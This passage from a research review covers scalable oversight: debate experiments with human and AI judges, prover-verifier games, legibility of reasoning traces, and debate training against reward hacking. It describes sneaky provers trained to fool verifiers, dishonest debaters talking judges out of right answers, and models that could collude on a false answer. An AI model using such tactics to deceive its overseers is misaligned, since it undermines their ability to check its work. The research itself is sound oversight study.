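| Parrish and colleagues, human judges | Extracts, and the story for five minutes | 75% | 72% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human judges | Only what the debaters quoted | About 50% | 84% |
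| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Only what the debaters quoted | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | Only what the debaters quoted | 48% | 76% |

The questions and judges varied, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, a judge who can't see the story starts out close to guessing, so almost any true quotation will help, while one who can search the story already has most of what the debaters could quote.

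Experiments with hidden text mostly test whether debate can deliver missing facts. Suppose page 60 of a 100-page inspection report mentions that the deck swayed when a school group crossed. If the engineer quotes that sentence, a mayor who has never seen the report learns something important, but one who has read it and doesn't understand why swaying matters learns nothing. The second mayor needs an explanation, and then has to decide whether it is sound.

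The quotations in these experiments were also unusually trustworthy because software confirmed that they came from the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, the dishonest side could invent a different story. Someone arguing about bridge vibration can quote a measurement, but no comparable tool confirms that the measurement supports the conclusion, unless the argument can be written as a formal proof.

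The same researchers tested how much the debaters' own words contributed. AI judges did worst when they saw arguments without quotations. They did much better with quotations alone than with both, because without the reasoning the dishonest side couldn't explain the evidence away. This may also be why the arguments added nothing in the 2022 experiment, where judges saw the extracts either way. The finding doesn't apply to proofs or calculations, where the reasoning is the evidence.

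### Judges who can see the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues found that the effect of debate varied across AI judges when nothing was hidden from them. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone.

| Judge | Effect of debate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | Somewhat more accurate |
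| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No reliable difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

Gemma 7B, the weakest of the four judges, gained nothing from debate even on the hidden-text tasks, where the debaters gave it facts it lacked. Debate may help judges that need it and are able to follow it, but four judges are too few to establish this.

Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or reduced their accuracy. The researchers suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning may lead it to ignore better reasoning from the debaters. They also note that developers mostly train and test models on answering questions, so judging a debate is unfamiliar. Some of these failures might disappear if models were trained to judge debates.

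In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, single critiques helped some judges who could see the whole problem, but the critics could agree with an answer they thought was right. In most debates, one side has to defend a wrong answer as well as it can, so the judge always hears a case for it.

### A hundred words per turn

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported five experiments with a total of 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, a limit chosen to keep readers' attention, so a whole debate was no longer than about 600 words.

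Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate, and then chose again. One pair of statements was about whether US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. For the two discussion groups in the table, the second figure was measured after the debate but before the discussion.

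| What participants received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. It looks larger than it probably is, because that group started well below the 50% that guessing would produce. If some participants were guessing and were unlucky the first time, their scores would have moved back towards 50% on a second guess even if they had learned nothing. Judging by the percentages, the group had 92 members, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

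The evidence for debate is stronger when the first row is combined with the two discussion groups, whose members had read the same kind of debate. Across all three, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Consultancy shows no sign of a similar gain, which suggests that having a second debater matters and that people don't improve just by thinking about a question twice.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports similar results from an earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among people who began with mainstream beliefs.

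In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 74% of the people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right, compared with 61% of everyone in that analysis. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

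AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates.

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall was just short of significance (p = .068), though its accuracy dropped by a similar amount after a consultancy. The researchers think the stronger models already knew most of the relevant facts, so debate could add little. A capable debater arguing for the wrong statement could still talk them out of a right answer.

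People had much more to learn. Nobody hid a document from them, but they lacked the facts, so they were more like the judges in the story experiments than like someone who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning. The statements were also fairly simple. A hundred words may be plenty to explain why supersonic airliners once had a market, but far too few for ten steps of reasoning about a vibrating bridge.

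Every debate had the same word limit, so the experiments can't show whether the limit reduced accuracy. They do show that people can benefit from a debate this short, which was uncertain after the 2022 null result.

### Letting the arguers agree

Debaters must keep defending the answer they started with, even when the other side has convinced them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested an alternative on 620 expert-level questions in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026). On each question, two strong models had disagreed without being prompted to, and one of them was right. At every turn, each model identified the point on which the disagreement depended, then either kept its answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns.

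This resembles cross-examination because it narrows a large dispute to a single step. The table gives the average accuracy of two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, across two pairs of strong models and three sets of questions.

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

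On average, judges of these debates did no better than if they had picked one of the two models' answers at random, which would have been right half the time. Judges did better when the models argued separately, without replying to each other. On the hardest set of questions, debate lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points compared with separate arguments. The opponent's replies seem to have made the right answer harder for these judges to recognise.

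Disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges most. With one of the pairs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers ranked three judges by how well they did without help. The stepwise consensus beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn from seeing two sides argue, while weaker ones find a settled answer easier to check.

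The weak judges did very little checking. When the two models agreed, the judges accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the judges' accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the agreed answers were correct. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the judges were. That strategy requires knowing which model is better, but the comparison still shows how little the judges contributed. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a poor judge can check the decisive step, although it is good evidence that strong models can often settle their own disagreements.

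Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and say that dishonest models would undermine debate just as much. That seems doubtful, because a debater gains nothing by agreeing with a false answer, so at least one side has a reason to object. Two models that both prefer a false answer could agree on it in a single turn, and these judges would probably have accepted it.

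### Word limits, rounds and summaries

Khan and colleagues are among the few researchers to have varied argument length. They ran a tournament in which two AI debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, each aimed for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. The AI judge favoured the longer arguments. The researchers found that AI judges sometimes preferred a longer argument even when it was worse, so they gave both sides the same length limit in their main experiments.

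They also tested length on people, using 32 questions and arguments of either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350 words. Accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% across all the human experiments with GPT-4 debaters, including this one, so a dramatic effect of length is unlikely. The length experiment was too small to rule out a difference of a few points. It also used hidden stories and verified quotations, so a short argument could succeed with one well-chosen quotation.

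In a survey of 16 of the judges, nine found longer debate arguments easier to judge and six noticed no difference. Thirteen relied mostly on quotations when deciding.

Even under equal limits, one side can still have an advantage unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that presentation tactics alone moved the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

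Another way to shorten a debate is to cut rounds. When Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three turns to one, the change had no reliable effect on judges' accuracy. In Khan's experiments, weaker AI judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same over six rounds. Together with the finding that one critique works as well as a full debate, these results suggest that later replies currently help AI judges little and can confuse the weakest.

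This result is disappointing for the engineer, whose best option was to restore the missing step in a later turn. But it may partly reflect how poorly arguers used their turns. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates that misled human judges, the honest side hadn't responded adequately to its opponent, and some honest debaters repeated old quotations instead of presenting new ones. An engineer who answers the sandbag argument by repeating that crowds make bridges sway would likewise gain nothing from the extra round.

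No published experiment seems to have summarised a debate before showing it to the judge. A summary would save a busy judge time, but the summariser could leave things out. For example, if the engineer restored the step about still loads in the second turn, a careless summary could remove it again, and neither debater would have a turn left to object.

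## Training models to write answers a weaker checker can follow

Few of the arguers in these debates were trained to write for a weak judge. Developers can train a model to do this by rewarding it when a weaker checker accepts its correct answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). The model's solutions stayed easy for people to check, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. Later work on this loss of accuracy, known as the legibility tax, mostly starts from this result.

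### The prover-verifier game

One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but the prover's original training used about a thousand times as much computing power. The researchers wanted the pair to come close to completeness and soundness, the two properties that theorists require of interactive proofs. Their strict definition of completeness also required the prover to get every answer right.

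Training alternates between the two models.

1. The researchers collect solutions to problems with known answers, half of them right and half wrong, and train the verifier to score the right ones higher.
2. They give the prover one of two roles at random. A helpful prover earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
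3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting state and begin the next round.

In each round, the verifier learns from the wrong solutions that fooled it in earlier rounds. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool it.

The prover's reward for a solution depends on how the verifier's score compares with the average for solutions the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If the score is above average, the prover gains the difference when the solution suits its role and loses the difference otherwise. If the score is below average, the prover always loses one point, so a helpful prover is penalized even when its solution is correct.

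Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, and it worked less well. They suspect the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could succeed by recognising the style without checking the maths. With the main reward, the two styles became hard to tell apart in later rounds.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the training changed the solution to one word problem. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model answered in two short sentences, one for each multiplication. After five rounds of training, the helpful prover simplified this solution by spelling it out. It restated each fact before using it, wrote out both multiplications and gave the conclusion separately.

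### What people could check

For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get right answers. It began solving each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

In the main human test, 75 people had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and left out four people who did no better than chance.

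People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately with each round of training. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover was much better at maths. They did worse on solutions from the prover trained only for right answers, and OpenAI says they made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less optimised ones.

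The helpful prover's wrong solutions were unintended mistakes, so this test provides little evidence about deliberate deception. In an earlier pilot, ten people had a minute to judge each solution from the sneaky prover, and their accuracy fell from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results.

One of the sneaky solutions shows why people might struggle. Two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution sets up the division correctly but gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to four gallons instead of three, so each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. Every other step is sound, and a reader with 45 seconds could easily skip checking the division.

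### How much the tax costs the user

The helpful prover's accuracy improved only half as much as that of a model trained for right answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model, which implies that the starting model got roughly 40% of the problems right.

To estimate this loss of accuracy roughly, suppose people misjudge 10% of the helpful prover's solutions and 20% of the other prover's, with the same rates for right and wrong solutions. These rates are invented, but their ratio is close to the one OpenAI reported.

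| Out of 100 problems | Trained only for right answers | Trained with the game |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers produced | 80 | 60 |
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 | 4 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 90 |

As in the opening example, the judge's verdicts improve, but the user gets fewer right answers. Here the user also accepts just as many wrong answers, because the legible model produces twice as many, which cancels out the judge's lower error rate.

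The comparison would favour the legible model if the other model's mistakes were much harder to catch than they are here, or if rejecting a right answer did little harm. It would also change if a model might mislead people on purpose, which is the main worry in scalable oversight. High accuracy on test problems would then be less reassuring.

### Checkers that are too weak or too strong

The game worked similarly with verifiers from about a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used in training. It failed with a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, where training became unstable and the provers were both weak and hard to follow. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with repeated promises to define useful concepts and ended with the answer that he paid 385 dollars.

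When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became good at maths, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. They also warn that they tuned the training for one verifier size, so other sizes might have worked with better settings.

These failures complicate using a small model as a stand-in for a human reader. If the stand-in is too weak, the prover may learn to write nonsense, and if it is too strong, training puts little pressure on the prover to write clearly. The main human test included only the prover trained against the thousandth-size verifier, so it's unclear which size best approximates a human reader.

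The method also needs problems with known answers. For a question that nobody can answer yet, developers would have to hope that the clear writing a model learned on problems they can grade carries over. The experiment used only one set of problems and did not test this.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The prover worked out its answer in the same text that the verifier checked, so pressure to write clearly may have limited its reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way that works and training another to turn the result into a readable proof.

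Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They trained a solver only to get right answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a solution for the verifier. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong answer in its sneaky role. In the sneaky role, the researchers show it the right answer so it can avoid that answer.

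Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept the model's correct answers, but the model no longer has to be right about everything. A system can therefore count as checkable even if it often makes mistakes.

The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the verifier scores them. In the table, $s$ is how far a version's score lies above the average of the four, in standard deviations.

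| What the translator writes | Reward if the score is above average | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful role, keeps the solver's right answer | $+s$ | $-2$ |
| Faithful role, keeps the solver's wrong answer | $-s$ | $-2$ |
| Faithful role, changes the answer | $-2$ | $-2$ |
| Sneaky role, gives a wrong answer | $+s$ | $-2$ |
| Sneaky role, gives the right answer | $-2$ | $-2$ |

The minus sign in the second row discourages the translator from making the best possible case for the solver's mistakes, but it doesn't encourage an obviously weak case either. With four versions, $s$ can't exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than a below-average one. A version just above average gets the highest reward.

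After training, the researchers tested each system on 1,024 problems.

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

By these figures, the translator eliminated the loss of accuracy, but the design almost guarantees this result because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer. The translator kept that answer 99.8% of the time. A program that copied the answer and put meaningless text above it would have scored 57.0%.

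To show that the tax is gone, the researchers would also need to show that the translations help a judge, but they ran no human test. They observed in samples that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and better structured, which is weak evidence that a judge could check them more reliably.

One of the published samples suggests the opposite. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gives 42 for the first day, calculates 126 for the second, and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but gives the answer as 126.

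The two arguments differ only in their last line. The wrong one may look better because its answer matches the number just above it. A judge who checks each written step will find no arithmetic error in either. To choose correctly, the judge has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the addition that was in the solver's original working but is missing here. The engineer's three-step argument about the bridge failed in much the same way.

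Comparing the translator with the ordinary game's score of 22.3% probably also overstates how much the translator helps. In the ordinary game, a single model had to write a clear proof straight away, while the translator could read another model's finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that not being able to reason first could be another main cause of the tax. If so, letting an ordinary prover think privately before writing might recover much of the lost accuracy without a separate translator.

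The models were also small and fairly old. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. A verifier a third of that size brought little visible improvement in legibility.

A faithful translator also has to argue for the solver's wrong answers. The solver is 56.9% accurate, so this happens on about 43% of problems. The translator isn't told which answers are wrong. If it can't tell, making every argument more convincing still helps on average, because the solver is right more often than it is wrong. Kim and Lee note in their mathematical proof that the faithful and sneaky translators both try to trick the verifier whenever the solver is wrong.

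The translator can also remove useful warning signs, because a solver that guesses or contradicts itself leaves traces in its working that a clean rewrite may hide. The method therefore preserves the solver's accuracy, but the judge's accuracy could rise or fall. Testing this would require showing judges the same right and wrong answers, once with the solver's working and once with the translation.

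Some reasoning models already write clear answers even when their reasoning is hard to follow. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning, then wrote coherent final answers. The illegibility may depend on how the model is run, since *r1 cot illegibility revisited* repeated the test on R1 through another provider and found far less illegible text.

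### Reasoning that a weaker model can continue

A judge who distrusts the polished answer can read the reasoning behind it, if that reasoning is clear enough. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito measured how much the reasoning of 12 openly available models helped weaker ones (*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, 2026). They collected 84,396 reasoning traces (the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer) on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles.

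A weaker model received the first three sentences of a trace, then the first six, and so on, and tried to finish the problem each time. The trace's score was how often the weaker model reached the right answer, averaged over these partial versions. Only traces that led to right answers counted. The table shows six of the 12 models.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for helping weaker models |
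|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

The most accurate model was one of the least helpful, but the next two in the table scored very well on helpfulness. Across models and subjects, the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.39. The correlation based only on the 12 models' overall ranks is about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship. So the evidence that accuracy itself makes reasoning harder to follow is weak.

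The result for length is much clearer. Longer traces helped weaker models more, with a correlation of 0.68. The scoring method somewhat favours longer traces because it compares traces at the same percentage of their length. OpenReasoning-32B's traces averaged 5,716 tokens (words or parts of words), and Gemma-3-12B's averaged 686. Halfway through an average OpenReasoning-32B trace, a weaker model has seen about four times as much text as an entire Gemma-3-12B trace contains.

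Still, length doesn't fully explain the ranking. When Roytburg and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, the new ranking correlated fairly well with the old one (0.73). The ranking also changed little when they left out partial traces that already contained the right answer. Some models do seem to write down more of the steps that a weaker reader needs.

Helping a reader to finish a problem is different from helping a judge to spot a mistake, so the researchers also asked weak models to decide whether whole traces were right or wrong. In mathematics, they judged the more helpful models' traces more accurately. On problems that most of the 12 models had got wrong, they scored 0.80 for Kimi-K2's traces and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1's, but only 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's. (The score, called F1, combines how many wrong traces a judge flags and how many of its flags are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

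On the science questions, Roytburg and colleagues found no such relationship after accounting for length. They think the weak judges lacked the necessary facts. A small model can recheck a line of algebra, but it can't derive a chemistry fact it never learned, however fully the argument is written out.

The tests involved no human readers, and none of the 12 models was trying to deceive anyone. Long traces could tire people, so the advantage of length may be smaller for a human judge than for a language model.

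Developers can train models directly for this kind of legibility. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and had a smaller model continue it. The larger model earned a reward if the smaller one reached the right answer, and this reward counted ten times as much as the one for the larger model's own success.

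Training a model to write for a weaker reader doesn't always reduce its accuracy. On one set of competition problems, a model trained this way scored 77.0%, compared with 76.2% after training for right answers alone. The corresponding figures were 92.0% and 89.4% for grade-school maths, and 14.8% and 11.6% for a much harder competition.

But the smaller model's task in this training was to finish the problem. It never had to decide whether to believe the reasoning, and it faced no writer trained to mislead it. Lee and colleagues show that reasoning can be both accurate and easy to continue, but not that a judge can tell whether it is correct.

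### Training for shorter reasoning

Comparing existing models can't show whether shortening causes the loss of legibility, because the models differ in many other ways. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by training GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning. Another model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer and whether a person could understand it. On difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200.

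The researchers then trained the shortened model to put back what was most informative. For a question $x$, the model writes several pieces of reasoning $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward for each pair is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to it. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other reasoning for the same question. Reasoning that could have led anywhere earns little.

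This second stage recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On two other question sets, it recovered 42% and 24% of the loss and again kept most of the reduction, and the model's accuracy there stayed the same or improved. Much of the loss therefore came from what the first stage had cut, and adding a small amount of well-chosen text could reverse it.

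The reward doesn't depend on whether the output is right, so reasoning that leads clearly to a wrong answer can earn it. The scores are an AI model's ratings of the text and don't show whether a judge would reach better verdicts. Anwar and colleagues also started from scores close to the maximum, so the full loss was only about a third of a point.

Other evidence suggests that shortening reasoning can be fairly harmless. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared three ways of rewarding shorter reasoning. Faithfulness mostly fell, meaning that a reader of the reasoning was less able to tell when a change to the question had changed the model's answer, but mainly because the answers became less consistent. The models still mentioned misleading hints in their questions about as often as before. The effect of shortening seems to depend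 on how the training rewards it and on what the reader is trying to detect.

### Debate training with a weakened judge

In the prover-verifier game, the verifier sees one solution at a time, and nobody points out mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added a critic and trained both sides of the debate.

A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to competition-style maths problems, and a second copy of the same model criticised them. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite acted as the judge and did not change during training. It voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Unlike Kirchner and colleagues, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, because nobody would have true answers for the tasks that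 most need oversight.

Models trained to persuade a fixed judge tend to learn whatever arguments persuade it, whether or not they are sound, so the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Training with a critic reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution. Accuracy then declined without the critic as the judge's verdicts became less reliable, but stayed near its peak with the critic. The choice of word limit made little difference.

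A model trained directly on the true answers reached 77.3%. The solver that had to convince a weak judge therefore peaked less than three percentage points lower, compared with a gap of 20 points in the 2024 game. The gap may be smaller partly because this solver could reason privately before writing the solution that the judge saw. The problems, models and rewards also differed between the two studies. Nobody tested whether people could follow the solutions.

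The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They compared three procedures:

- the judge reads only the solution
- the judge reads the solution and a critique
- the judge reads the solution, a critique and the solver's rebuttal

The judge's verdicts agreed least with the truth when it saw only the solution, more when it also saw a critique, and most when it saw a rebuttal as well. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the solver trained under the weakened judge became nearly as accurate as one trained under the normal judge with a critique but no rebuttal. In preliminary experiments, adding a rebuttal showed no benefit for the normal judge.

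Later rounds had rarely helped in debates without training, so these results support Elasky and colleagues' suggestion that training might make those rounds more useful. But the critics and solvers did not always use their turns well. Under the weakened judge, critics often invented mistakes, so rebuttals may have helped partly by letting the solver answer false accusations.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge only by giving it less opportunity to think, so it knew as much as before. A judge who had never learned the relevant mathematics might gain less from an extra round, since the rebuttal could be as hard to follow as the original solution.

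The researchers also tested whether smaller steps would help the judge. With no critic involved, they had the solver write numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell faster. They suspect that following the format took effort away from the mathematics. The prover-verifier game, by contrast, required no format. Its spelled-out style developed through training, with a verifier that improved from round to round.

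In another experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its verdict. A model can therefore recognise the right answer and still struggle to learn how to convince a weaker judge.
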